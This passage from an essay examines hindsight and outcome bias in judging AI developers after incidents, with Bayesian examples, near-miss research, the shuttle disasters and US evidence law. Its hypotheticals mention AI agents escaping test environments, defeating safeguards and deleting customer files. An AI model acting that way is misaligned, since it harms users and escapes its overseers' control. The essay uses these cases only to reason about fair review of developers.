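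Jurors can give even a relevant outcome too much weight. American federal judges may exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Wittlin advises them to weigh the risk that jurors will overrate the outcome against the risk that they will reach the wrong verdict without it. She would usually let jurors hear about the outcome if the case is close and the outcome would change most rational jurors' votes. She would exclude it if it is such weak evidence that only bias would make it decisive.

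### What the developer knew

An outcome is most useful as evidence when the people who know the facts aren't revealing them. According to *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003), an outcome should change a court's view of what a defendant believed when the defendant was in a position to know about the risk and is now unable or unwilling to tell the court everything. A developer with unpublished test results may well meet both conditions.

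Sanchirico argues that an accident is evidence that the defendant thought the risk was high. The accident makes it more probable that the true risk was high, and a defendant in a position to know probably had some idea of the true risk. If the defendant had known everything in advance, the accident would prove that they had expected it. Real defendants know much less, so the inference is weaker, but it still has some force.

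Suppose one urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black ones, and another holds 25 red and 75 black. An experimenter tosses a coin to choose an urn, draws a ball, shows it only to a first group of people, and puts it back. This group should think there is a 75% chance that the urn is the mostly red one if the ball is red, and a 25% chance if it is black. A second group, which hasn't seen the ball, should think the two colors equally likely.

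The experimenter then draws another ball in front of everyone, and it is red. Sanchirico asks what the second group should now infer about the first group's beliefs before this draw. The red ball raises the chance that the urn is the mostly red one to 75%, so the chance that the first group saw a red ball rises from 50% to 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Sanchirico says that, similarly, a microwave oven that blows up in a customer's apartment is evidence of how often the ovens blew up in the manufacturer's laboratory.

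A reviewer could easily take this inference too far. In the same example, the second group's own estimate that the urn is mostly red rises from 50% to 75%. But its best estimate of what the first group believed should rise only from 50% to about 56%, because the first group may have seen a black ball. That small rise is justified, but people who assume the first group was as confident as they now are make the usual hindsight error.

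Now suppose a developer tests a model before release and doesn't publish the result. A fifth of such models have a serious flaw. The test raises an alarm for 80% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. Harm follows the release of 10% of flawed models and 1% of sound ones. For simplicity, assume the developer would have released the model whatever the test showed. If harm follows, the chance that the developer saw an alarm rises from 24% to 60%.

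If the developer hands over complete and genuine test records that show no alarm, the 60% probability that the test had warned the developer falls to zero, however terrible the harm was. Sanchirico describes the outcome as a stand-in for what the defendant knew, and says it has no further value once a court can find that out by other means. The harm still raises the probability that the model had a flaw from about 5% to about 36%, and the reviewer can still ask whether the developer should have used a better test.

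Partial disclosure weakens the inference from a bad outcome to a bad decision less than full disclosure does, especially if the developer chose what to hand over. If California is right that OpenAI withheld details from the state's investigators, a court has more reason to draw conclusions from the July attack than it would if it had the full records. The court should still allow for innocent reasons for secrecy, such as keeping details of a weakness away from attackers. Wittlin adds that when courts are willing to consider outcomes, defendants with better evidence in their favor have a reason to produce it.

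Sanchirico's argument also gives some reason to doubt the experiments. The jurors in the drawbridge trial could reasonably have thought that the city, having built and operated the bridge, knew more about it than the testimony revealed. Some of the gap between the committee's votes and the jurors' verdicts may therefore come from fair inference rather than bias.

Sanchirico accepts that jurors may also be biased, in which case bias adds an unfair shift to the fair one. But if jurors give the outcome too little weight as evidence, hindsight bias could bring them closer to the right answer, and removing it would make their verdicts worse. The two errors could offset each other in this way, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be the same size.

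*The skewing effect of outcome evidence* (Pelled, 2023) describes a debate among scholars over whether hindsight bias distorts courts' judgments or courts are properly updating their estimates. Even a proper update can create bad incentives. If a court can measure a developer's care only roughly, it should suspect after an accident that the developer took less care than it measured. A developer that took just enough care will then tend to look slightly negligent, and one that expects this may overspend on precautions or hold back a useful model. But if careless developers would otherwise often escape liability, the same suspicion gives them a reason to take more care.

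### A defense of hindsight bias

Wittlin and Sanchirico both accept that hindsight bias is an error and want to separate it from fair inference. The philosopher Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is itself rational. On one of his definitions, people show it if learning that an event happened raises their estimate of how strongly the earlier evidence pointed to it:

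E(S | H) > E(S)

Here H is the event, S is how strongly the evidence available beforehand supported H, and E is a person's best estimate of S. When E rises after the person learns that H happened, psychologists usually treat the rise as a mistake, since the event can't change what the earlier evidence supported. Hedden agrees that it can't, but replies that the event can still help people estimate how strong that support was.

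His first argument resembles Sanchirico's. Evidence points toward the truth more often than away from it, so when an event happens, that is a sign that someone had evidence for it beforehand. The mock jurors in the railroad case had read expert testimony and an official declaration that the track was hazardous, but someone who had worked on the railroad for years would have known much that no briefing could convey.

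Hedden's second argument applies even if the reviewer has read every document, because the reviewer can still be unsure what the documents support. Hedden imagines an analyst with data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember one step of a formula. One version of the formula gives a person exposed to the chemical a 99.9% chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. The analyst has no idea which is right, and then learns that an exposed person got the cancer. The analyst should now be almost certain that the first version was right, and that the data had pointed to cancer all along.

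He supports this with a symmetry in probability theory. Whenever A makes B more probable, B also makes A more probable. If a reliable expert says that your evidence for an event is stronger than you thought, you should become more confident that the event will happen. So if you learn that the event happened, you should become more confident that the evidence for it was strong.

This argument matters for AI because competent engineers can look at the same test results and disagree about how dangerous a model is. If harm follows, it becomes more likely that the more worried engineer read the results correctly. But the harm may be only weak evidence of this. In the cancer example, one reading makes the event 999 times as probable as the other does. If one engineer had put the risk at 2% and another at 1%, the harm would only double the odds in favor of the first.

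The blog post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* makes a similar case about people's memories of their own opinions, though Wittlin and Sanchirico think any shift in those memories is irrational. If you trust your judgment but aren't sure what you thought, the fact that an event happened is a sign that you had partly expected it. A commenter objected that the earlier probability is a fixed quantity, which is true, but people can be unsure of a fixed quantity and learn more about it. The argument doesn't apply when the opinion was recorded, because an engineer who wrote down 1% before the release doesn't need to infer what they thought.

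Hedden's critics can reply that people also change their judgments when they have nothing to learn from the outcome. Studies of outcome bias hold the probabilities constant to rule out such learning, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) explains. Neither of Hedden's arguments applies to Baron and Hershey's roulette wheel, yet people still rated the losers' decisions lower. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024) argues that psychologists often recognize Hedden's points and design their studies to account for them, and that ample evidence for both biases remains.

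The reply works better for outcome bias than for hindsight bias. Wittlin cites an experiment by Kelman, Fallas and Folger in which people could confidently calculate how probable an event had been, and learning that it had happened did not change their estimates. Hedden's theory predicts this. The estimates of Fischhoff's students did shift, even though the students had all read the same passage. But it is hard to say what probabilities a 150-word passage about the Gurkhas supports. Most of the endings he gave them were also false, so a student who sensibly tried to learn from the ending would often have learned the wrong thing.

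Hedden has more trouble explaining other results, such as the larger bias among people who watched an animation of an accident or who had to think of only a few reasons for an outcome. Neither condition seems to make the outcome better evidence of what anyone could have known. Hedden allows that people may shift more than the evidence warrants, or shift to protect their self-esteem. So his argument shows that some shift is often reasonable, but not that the shifts people make are the right size.

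People may also count the outcome twice when they judge a decision. For *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch asked people online about the decision to give London the 2012 Games. People's view of the decision was affected independently by how successful they thought the Games had been and by how foreseeable they thought that outcome was. The study is only suggestive, because it concerns one widely known event and compares people's opinions. But if reviews of AI incidents work the same way, a reviewer could fairly conclude from the harm that the risk had been high, and then unfairly mark the decision down again because it ended badly.

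Reviewers can also count the harm twice when they read documents. Suppose the harm has already raised the probability that the developer was careless from 20% to 71%, and the reviewer then reads a vague memo about possible risks. Someone who didn't know the outcome would think that careful and careless developers were equally likely to have such a memo. The reviewer, who knows what happened, sees it as an ignored warning and thinks a careless developer is three times as likely as a careful one to have it. That raises the probability to 88%, although the memo added no evidence.

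Hedden worries that attempts to correct hindsight bias could make judgments less accurate. This is a good objection to hiding the outcome from a reviewer who lacks the developer's evidence, but not to having reviewers write out how things might have gone differently, since Wittlin points out that people who consider how likely each outcome was, given the facts at the time, are doing what Bayes' rule requires. She cites a study by Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff in which people didn't look for the second half of the likelihood ratio but used it when given it. In a post-incident review, the second half is how often careful releases end in the same harm.

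### A test for reviewers

Reviewers who want to use the harm as evidence against a developer can check their reasoning with five questions:

1. What unknown fact does the harm help to establish? It might be how dangerous the model was or what a test had shown. If the reviewer can't name one, the harm should not affect the verdict.
2. Can the reviewer find out that fact directly? If complete records settle it, the reviewer should rely on them.
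3. How often does this kind of harm follow careful releases, and how often careless ones? The estimates should rest on something other than the incident itself. If the two rates are close, the harm shows very little.
4. Does the fact bear on what the developer knew or should have known? A flaw that no reasonable test would have found explains the harm but doesn't make the release careless.
5. Has the reviewer already counted the harm? It may have influenced the starting estimate, the reading of an ambiguous memo, or the figure that an expert gave after the incident.

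A report might argue that because an AI agent deleted a customer's files a week after its release, the developer can't have tested it properly. If the test logs are complete, the reviewer should read them and judge the testing from them. If the developer has lost the logs or won't hand them over, the deletion becomes useful evidence. The report's conclusion is probably right if a standard test catches nearly every agent that deletes files, but it is hindsight bias if well-tested agents delete files almost as often as badly tested ones.

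A reviewer who asks the five questions about each incident can still go wrong in choosing which incidents to review. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that people who select cases by their outcome will find fault even with sound forecasts. If a shop sells none of an item one day, any forecast above zero was too high, although zero would usually have been a worse forecast. Similarly, a developer that correctly puts the risk of each of 100 releases at 1% should expect about one of them to go wrong. A reviewer who examines only that release will see a 1% estimate followed by a disaster. The reviewer can't tell whether the developer underestimates risk without also scoring its estimates for the other 99.

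## How good outcomes and near misses hide bad decisions

A few of those other 99 releases may have been careless and lucky. A reviewer might well approve of them anyway, because a good result can make a decision look better than it was, just as a bad one can make it look worse. Some of the clearest evidence for this comes from research on near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not.

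### Managers who got lucky

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and people working for NASA to rate a project manager. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss that ended well only by chance. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but their ratings after the failure were significantly different. Only luck separated the near miss from the failure, so the better outcome was no evidence that the manager had made better decisions.

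Dillon and Tinsley also found that participants who knew of earlier near misses chose a riskier option than participants who didn't. Those who knew felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. So a developer's staff might write down the same 1% risk before and after a near miss but be more willing to accept it afterwards. A reviewer couldn't tell this from the figures.

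Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes later studies of floods and hurricanes by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, in which risk experts, like members of the public, took fewer precautions after a near miss.

These experiments mostly asked people to imagine a situation. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) used real money and found a different result. Its 160 participants faced a wheel with 18 fields, one of which cost an uninsured player 18 units of the game's currency. A near loss meant the wheel stopped on a field next to that one. Participants who stated what insurance was worth to them didn't significantly change their price after a near loss. When participants traded insurance with each other, buyers raised their bids by about 0.26 units after a near loss, which means they became more cautious.

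One possible explanation is that everyone could see the chance of losing was 1 in 18, so they could learn nothing about the odds from a near loss. An engineer deciding whether to release a model doesn't know the odds, and may treat a near miss as information about them. But each participant also saw only about two near losses, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

### Proof of safety or warning

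People can interpret the same near miss in opposite ways. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if people take it as a sign that the system can cope, and "vulnerable" if they take it as a sign that the system nearly failed. If an AI agent gets out of its test environment and does no damage, one manager may conclude that escapes are harmless, while another may conclude that the company was lucky.

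*How Near‐Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) distinguishes near misses that people see as disasters that did not occur from those they see as disasters that almost happened. People take more risks after the first kind. According to Dillon, details of the harm that nearly followed make a near miss less reassuring. Readers of an incident report are therefore more likely to become complacent if it records only "no customer data lost" than if it also lists the data the agent could have reached.

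Whether a near miss is seen as a warning also depends on who is judging it. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal as a Psychological Trait* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 respondents, that measures how inclined a person is to see near misses as warnings. If one person classifies a company's near misses, the classifications may partly reflect that person's temperament.

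A near miss provides two pieces of evidence, that the dangerous event happened and that no harm followed. Suppose a developer expects an agent to escape in one test in 1,000, and expects a tenth of escapes to do serious harm. The expected risk of serious harm is then 1 in 10,000 per test. In the next 100 tests, the agent escapes five times without causing harm.

The developer can learn very little from the five harmless endings. If a tenth of escapes do harm, five in a row will still be harmless 59% of the time. The escapes are much more informative, because they suggest that the agent gets out in about 5% of tests. At that rate, the risk of harm is about 1 in 200 per test, fifty times the original estimate. Even if the staff now think that only one escape in 20 does harm, the risk is still 25 times the original estimate.

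If an AI agent gets past one safeguard and a second stops it as designed, the near miss is some evidence that the second safeguard works. A reviewer should therefore find out what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again. But studying the incident closely may not be enough. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, links risky choices after near misses to neglect of base rates (how often something happens in general), and argues that attention to the details of one case makes this neglect worse. Staff could write an excellent account of the latest near miss without considering how many came before it.

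### Challenger and Columbia

The best-known examples come from the American space shuttle. In the years before 1986, engineers repeatedly found, and openly documented, that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of its booster rockets had eroded in flight. But the shuttle kept returning safely, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how NASA came to treat each safe return as confirmation that the erosion was acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. In her account, nobody had to be reckless for it to happen, and the people who approved the 1986 Challenger launch sincerely believed it was safe.

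On January 27, 1986, forecasters predicted below-freezing temperatures for the next morning's launch of *Challenger*. Engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol feared that the cold would stop the O-rings from sealing, and urged NASA to wait. Motherboard's *How Mistakes Were Made* quotes NASA manager Larry Mulloy's reply: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch — next April?" According to Barkett and colleagues, schedule pressure had by then reversed the burden of proof, so the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk, apparently because they had got away with it before.

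NASA lost the space shuttle *Columbia* on February 1, 2003, after a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing during launch. Engineers noticed the strike during the mission and asked for better pictures of the damage, but managers dismissed the concern, partly because earlier flights had survived foam strikes. According to New Space Economy's summary, the official investigation concluded that NASA's culture and faulty thinking mattered as much as any physical defect.

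A long run of safe flights is some evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling it logically invalid to infer safety from the absence of disaster. But the *Challenger* disaster followed only 24 missions. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 25 per launch, the shuttle would still have survived all 24 about 38% of the time. An almost perfectly safe shuttle would have survived them nearly 100% of the time, so the record was less than three times as probable for a nearly perfect shuttle as for a very dangerous one. The flights with damaged seals also showed that part of the design was not working as intended.

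### Whether hindsight shaped these accounts

Investigators knew which part had failed before they read the files. NASA must have been tracking many other problems that never destroyed a shuttle, but no famous book explains how it came to accept those. Words such as "deviance" and "drift" also make it sound as if NASA was heading for disaster from the start.

Tinsley has argued that near misses precede most disasters caused by people. That may well be true, but judging how well near misses predict disaster also requires counting them in projects that had no disaster. If 90% of projects that end in disaster had near misses beforehand, but so did 60% of the others, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

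The same problem affects the argument about organizational drift. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in every industry examined, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. This suggests that drift is common, so an investigator can expect to find some after any disaster, and finding it is only weak evidence that it caused that disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure.

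One way to test a historical account for hindsight is to check whether it holds up using only the information people had at the time. The *Challenger* account passes this test rather well. The engineers warned about the cold the night before the launch, and the data to support them already existed. The commission later reviewed all the earlier flights and found seal damage on all four of the coldest but on only three of the 20 or so warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about 1 in 300. That figure overstates the case a little because the commission chose the dividing line between cold and warm flights after seeing the data, but the engineers had suspected cold before the launch.

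In the discussion before the launch, people compared the temperatures only of flights that had seal damage. Some of those flights had been warm, so the link between cold and seal damage couldn't be seen without including the flights without damage. This evidence shows that the objection deserved an answer that NASA didn't have, though it doesn't prove that the launch was likely to end in disaster, since damaged seals had held on every previous flight.

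A critic who says that *Columbia*'s managers should have known the foam had fatally damaged the wing is relying heavily on the outcome. It takes less hindsight to say that they should have agreed to get better pictures, because a modest chance of serious damage would have justified a modest effort to check.

### Who gets reviewed

The engineers erred by looking at temperatures only for flights where something had gone wrong. A system of post-incident reviews has the same flaw by design. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, 200 of the 1,000 releases were careless. Harm followed 20 of the careless releases and 8 of the careful ones. Reviewers who look only at cases of harm will examine these 28 releases and miss the other 180 careless ones. Nine in ten careless developers therefore avoid review, even though every careful developer that had bad luck has to defend itself.

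A reviewer who judged all 28 correctly would still miss those 180. The careless developers might also learn the wrong lesson from their success and take a bigger risk next time, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did.

People's wish to investigate an incident depends on its outcome. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) had 212 people read about three hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation into each. The researchers kept the events the same but varied what happened to the patient.

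| What happened to the patient | Importance of investigating (1 to 5) | Staff responsibility (1 to 5) | Punitive recommendations chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no harm | 4.09 | 2.99 | 42 |
| Severe harm | 4.48 | 3.16 | 45 |
| Death | 4.73 | 3.25 | 67 |

The outcome affected ratings of how important an investigation was more than ratings of staff responsibility. All the importance ratings were high, but a hospital with time for only a few investigations must rank its incidents, and those that harmed nobody would probably come last. Participants thought the incidents were equally avoidable whatever the outcome, so they had no reason to think there was less to learn from the harmless ones. Patient safety experts showed these patterns too, though less strongly.

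Investigators never hear about many near misses. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* describes a survey of 349 nurses in which only 33% correctly recognized a near miss, and 50.7% said they rarely or never reported them. In the NASA research that ScienceBlog describes, people recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders stressed the project's importance. A developer that reports many near misses may therefore be more careful than one that reports none, and if a regulator penalizes developers for reporting many, they will soon report fewer.

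Some regulators investigate increases in risk without waiting for harm. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, the American nuclear regulator sends an inspection team when an equipment fault or human error has sufficiently raised the risk of damage to a reactor's core, even if nothing has leaked. An AI regulator could likewise investigate when an agent defeats a safeguard, or review a sample of AI releases that ended well.

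Courts can't easily review bad decisions that harmed nobody, because a negligence suit requires someone who was harmed. *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2015) argues that, among activities that might hurt others, requiring actual harm doesn't help separate good risk-taking from bad, because the conduct is the same whether or not it hurts anyone. That is true if the court already knows everything about the conduct. If it doesn't, it can still use the harm as evidence about the conduct, but it gets this evidence only from the cases brought before it.

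### Three defenses that can excuse too much

A developer whose decision is reviewed can cite research on hindsight bias in its defense. It may argue that the harm was unprecedented, that nobody had tested for it, or that its critics know how things turned out. These arguments can be valid, but they can also excuse a developer's failure to look for the harm.

Any accident is unprecedented if one describes it in enough detail. *Each unique, and each was supposed to be impossible*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes this point about the nuclear accidents at Windscale, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The details of each accident were new, but after four accidents that was no longer much of an excuse. A critic can be unfair in the opposite way by describing the harm so broadly ("an AI system did damage") that anyone could have foreseen it.

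To judge whether a harm was foreseeable, the reviewer needs to describe the danger at the level of detail relevant to the precaution. If an agent escapes through a software flaw that nobody knew about, the developer probably couldn't have fixed that flaw in advance. But it may have known that agents look for ways out, and it could have kept valuable passwords off the machine. The flaw's novelty doesn't excuse leaving the passwords there. The defense that the harm was unforeseeable is sound if no precaution that made sense beforehand, against any foreseeable form of the danger, would have prevented it.

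Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, call it a misconception that disasters such as *Challenger* and Chernobyl were freak accidents. They argue that people knew about the hazards and didn't act on them. They are probably right about many famous cases, but people pick those cases as examples partly because the warnings were so striking, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that the next incident had warnings too.

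"Nobody had tested for it" is a sound defense if the test would have looked like poor value at the time, as one of thousands the developer could have paid for. But often the developer decided not to run the test, so its ignorance results from the decision under review. If an engineer proposed the test and a manager cut it to meet a launch date, the missing result can't excuse the manager. Otherwise, a developer that tested and found a problem would fare worse in a review than one that deliberately avoided finding out.

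When no company runs a test, the reason also matters. If none of them can yet design it, that is a reason for leniency. If they all skip it because it is slow and their competitors skip it too, the industry's practice shows only that they face the same pressure. Barkett and colleagues warn that when a technology has no mature safety standard, whatever the industry does becomes the standard.

People sometimes rely on a past success instead of a new test. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and fatal crashes followed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by citing the uneventful release of its last model when the new one can do things the last one couldn't. A past release is good evidence only to the extent that the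 new model, its safeguards and its uses resemble the old ones.

Developers can fairly complain of hindsight when critics rely on facts that emerged later, or pick one worrying message out of hundreds that looked just like it. The complaint fails when somebody made the same criticism beforehand, as Thiokol's engineers did when they objected to launching Challenger in the cold. A reviewer can ask whether a competent person could have written the criticism the day before the release, using only the documents that existed then. If so, the developer has to answer it on its merits. Judges face the same problem when they decide whether to dismiss an investor's claim as "fraud by hindsight".

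An early objection doesn't prove that a decision was bad. If an engineer objected to each of the last 30 releases and the first 29 went well, the thirtieth warning looks prophetic only because of what followed. The reviewer should look at how specific the objection was, what evidence supported it and how the developer replied. A developer that considered the warning and gave good reasons for going ahead may have been right to do so. One that gave no reasons can't fairly say the warning looks important only in hindsight.

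### Careless then, acceptable now

New knowledge can also make a careless decision look better by the time of a trial. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a treatment that is unreasonable given the medical evidence at the time, and the patient suffers a serious side effect. Before the trial, new studies show that the treatment was a reasonable choice. Should the doctor still have to pay damages?

*Ex-post right, ex-ante wrong* (2014), an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, argues that a doctor should be liable for treatment that was unreasonable when it was given, even if it looks reasonable by the time of trial. It argues the same for a manufacturer whose product was unreasonably dangerous by the standards of the day it was sold. The article found no reported case in which anyone had sued on this basis, although courts see many cases of the reverse, in which conduct was reasonable at the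 time but looks wrong now. It suggests that lawyers assume the law treats conduct as reasonable if it is reasonable at the time of trial, and argues that they are mistaken.

The article defends this liability as both efficient and just. A variation on the example of the $20 million round of testing shows how the efficiency argument can work. Suppose that, based on the evidence before release, there is a 90% chance that the risk of a $1 billion disaster is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is 15%. The average risk is 2.4%, so the expected harm is $24 million and the developer should pay for the test. Suppose also that everyone will know the true risk by the time of any trial.

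If courts judge by what they know at the trial, the developer will pay only if the risk turns out to have been 15%. Its expected liability for skipping the test is 10% × 15% × $1 billion, or $15 million, which is less than the test costs, so it saves money by being careless. If courts judge by what the developer knew at the time, its expected liability is the full $24 million, and it has a reason to run the test.

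The argument from justice is that the developer exposed people to a risk it had no good reason to think acceptable, and one of them was hurt. *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* supports both this argument and the one about incentives with its account of negligence law, in which a careless person should face liability equal to the foreseeable risk they created. A critic could reply that a careful doctor today would offer the patient the same treatment, so it is odd to say that a wrong caused the injury. That objection has some force when applied to what the patient lost, but it doesn't answer the argument about incentives, because the doctor had to choose before the new studies existed.

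This kind of claim would also be hard to win. Jurors who know that experts now accept the treatment may struggle to imagine how reckless it once looked, a form of hindsight bias that helps the defendant. An AI developer could benefit in the same way if it released a model without a safeguard that everyone then thought essential, and researchers later found that the safeguard rarely helped.

The article also proposes that in certain cases an injurer should be liable if the conduct was wrong given what was known either at the time of the decision or at the time of the trial. As a general rule for AI developers, that would go too far. It would stop careless developers from escaping liability, but it would also make careful ones liable because of facts that nobody had when they made the decision.

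## Legal rules for judging a decision as of its own time

Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, argues that judges found ways to limit hindsight bias without studying psychology. He compares them with civil engineers, who can't calculate exactly how much support a building needs, so they multiply their estimate by a safety factor of three to eight. The building then stands even if the estimate was poor. Similarly, courts rarely rely on a warning to make people ignore an outcome, and instead change the evidence or the question.

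Rachlinski, who ran the drawbridge experiment with Kamin, describes two ways a court can judge a decision as of its own time. It can keep out information that nobody could have had beforehand. Or it can apply a standard that existed before the harm, so that nobody has to estimate afterwards how probable the harm looked.

He says no known method makes people judge in hindsight as they would have in foresight. That is too strong, since working through other outcomes removed about two thirds of the gap in Lowe and Reckers's experiment. He also points out that the methods that help require people to explain other outcomes in detail or draw diagrams of them, and trials don't include such exercises. He doubts a simpler proposal too, which is to make plaintiffs prove their case by "clear and convincing" evidence. The higher standard wouldn't vary with the strength of the bias, so it could correct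 too little in one case and too much in another.

### Repairs made after the harm

After an accident, a company usually fixes whatever went wrong, and a jury may take the fix as an admission of fault. *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence therefore bars plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule covers any measure that would have made the injury less likely. According to the drafting committee's notes, this includes making repairs, installing new safety devices, changing company rules and firing employees.

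The committee gave two reasons for the rule. The first was that a fix is weak evidence of fault, because careful companies learn from accidents too. The committee cited an English judge, Baron Bramwell, who in 1869 rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". But the committee conceded that this reason alone wouldn't justify the rule, since a fix can still be some evidence of fault. It relied more on the second reason, that people may hesitate to make things safer if a court can use the improvement against them.

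In a federal negligence suit over the Hugging Face attack, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 would bar a plaintiff from using OpenAI's later, stricter monitoring rules to prove that the old ones were careless. The plaintiff would have to rely on what OpenAI knew before the attack.

The rule protects only changes made after the injury. Suppose an AI developer releases a model in March, adds a safeguard in May, and is sued over harm that happened in April. The May change is protected. If the harm happened in June, the plaintiff can tell the jury about the May change, even though it came two months after the release. A careful juror would then have to ask whether, in March, the developer already had the reason for the change.

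A court may also admit evidence of a later fix for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the developer disputes it, proving that the precaution was feasible. A developer that says it couldn't have monitored every training run may have to explain why it began doing so three weeks later. It can usually avoid this by conceding that monitoring was possible and arguing only that it wasn't worth the cost. Even if admitted, the evidence needs careful interpretation, because a precaution that is feasible for an AI developer in August may not have been feasible in March.

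Rule 407 doesn't cover fixes made by someone who is not a party to the suit. In *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation* (2017), a federal court in Louisiana cited earlier decisions that let juries hear about such repairs. If one developer has an accident and its competitors all tighten their safeguards, a plaintiff might be able to use the competitors' changes as evidence against the developer. Those changes raise the same hindsight problem as the developer's own would, because the competitors also learned from the accident.

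The same court held that Rule 407 did not bar most of a report on the cause of the accident. Massachusetts, by contrast, also excludes the results of a defendant's own investigation, according to the state's *Guide to Evidence Section 407. Subsequent remedial measures* (2026).

California has a similar rule in section 1151 of its Evidence Code. The section, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, bars using later precautions to prove "negligence or culpable conduct" but doesn't mention defective products. The Supreme Court of California decided *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974) on the basis of this omission. A passenger was seriously injured when a Scout vehicle plunged 500 feet into a canyon, and he blamed its aluminum alloy gearbox. The jury heard that the manufacturer had switched to iron three years after the accident, and awarded him $700,000.

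The court upheld the verdict, ruling that section 1151 doesn't apply to strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. It also doubted that a company selling tens of thousands of vehicles would risk thousands more lawsuits by leaving a fault in place just to keep evidence from one jury. The dissenting judge replied that carmakers change hundreds of things every year to cut costs or please customers, and that a jury that hears of only one change may give it far too much weight. This objection applies well to AI developers, who constantly revise their models and rules.

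A developer's protection can therefore depend on which court hears the case. If a model counts as a product, a California state court could let the jury hear about a later safeguard as proof of a design defect. A federal court there would probably exclude it, because the Ninth Circuit (2019), the federal appeals court that covers California, has recognized that Rule 407 governs in federal court.

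Excluding evidence of later fixes also keeps useful information from the jury. Suppose that two days after an incident, a developer turns on a monitoring tool its engineers built a year earlier. The speed of the fix suggests that the safeguard was ready to use and took little effort to turn on. The plaintiff can still prove from older documents that the tool existed, but the jury may never hear how easily the developer turned it on. Rachlinski accepts that such rules may be an overreaction if hindsight bias is small. They also don't remove the largest source of the bias, which is the jury's knowledge that the harm happened.

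### Fraud by hindsight

Investors who lose money often say that a company must have known about its troubles earlier than it admitted. In *Denny v. Barber* (1978), shareholders accused a bank of hiding bad loans and speculative investments. The bank had issued optimistic reports in 1973 and early 1974, then disclosed the problems late in 1974. Judge Henry Friendly, writing for a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal because the complaint gave no particular reason to think that the managers had known of the problems when they wrote the earlier reports, or had been reckless in not knowing. He wrote that the shareholders had "simply seized upon disclosures" in later reports, and he called this "fraud by hindsight".

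Suppose an AI developer tells its shareholders in March that its agents cannot escape their test environment. In July it announces that one did, and the share price falls. Under *Denny*, shareholders can't base a fraud claim on the July announcement alone. They need evidence from March or earlier, such as a test in which an agent escaped or a message warning the executive who made the statement. This requirement is fair, because a false statement is fraud only if the speaker knew or recklessly ignored the truth.

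American judges can dismiss a suit at the start, when they have only the plaintiff's complaint, or later, after the two sides have exchanged evidence. Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort (2004), in *Fraud by Hindsight*, point out that a failed forecast is most useful as evidence at the start. If managers have some ability to predict their company's results, a badly wrong forecast is at least weak evidence of fraud. Later, when the court can read what the managers read, the failed forecast adds less information and hindsight bias becomes the greater danger. A doctrine meant to reduce that bias should therefore appear mostly in the later rulings.

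Gulati and colleagues found the reverse in a study of 1,097 opinions in securities class actions from 1991 to 2002. Of these, 320 used the phrase "fraud by hindsight", and about 93% of those came at the first stage. Defendants won 70% of the cases in which judges used the phrase, and 47% of the others. Gulati and colleagues conclude that judges mainly used hindsight as a reason to clear crowded dockets of suits they distrusted.

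Neither figure proves this, because a judge who has already decided to dismiss a suit may add a well-known phrase to the opinion, in which case the phrase didn't cause the defendant's victory. Securities suits also rarely get past the first stage. From 1997 to 2002, only 12% of the opinions that did not use the phrase came after the exchange of evidence, compared with 3% of those that did. That gap is much smaller than one would expect from the 93% figure.

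Their better evidence is that judges used the phrase almost entirely when deciding what managers had actually known, and hardly ever when deciding whether an early warning sign had been important enough to disclose. Hindsight bias should distort judgments of importance more directly, because knowing the outcome makes earlier signs stand out. Kneer and Machery's bath experiment is consistent with this, since the outcome affected what people thought the mother should have known, but not what they thought she knew.

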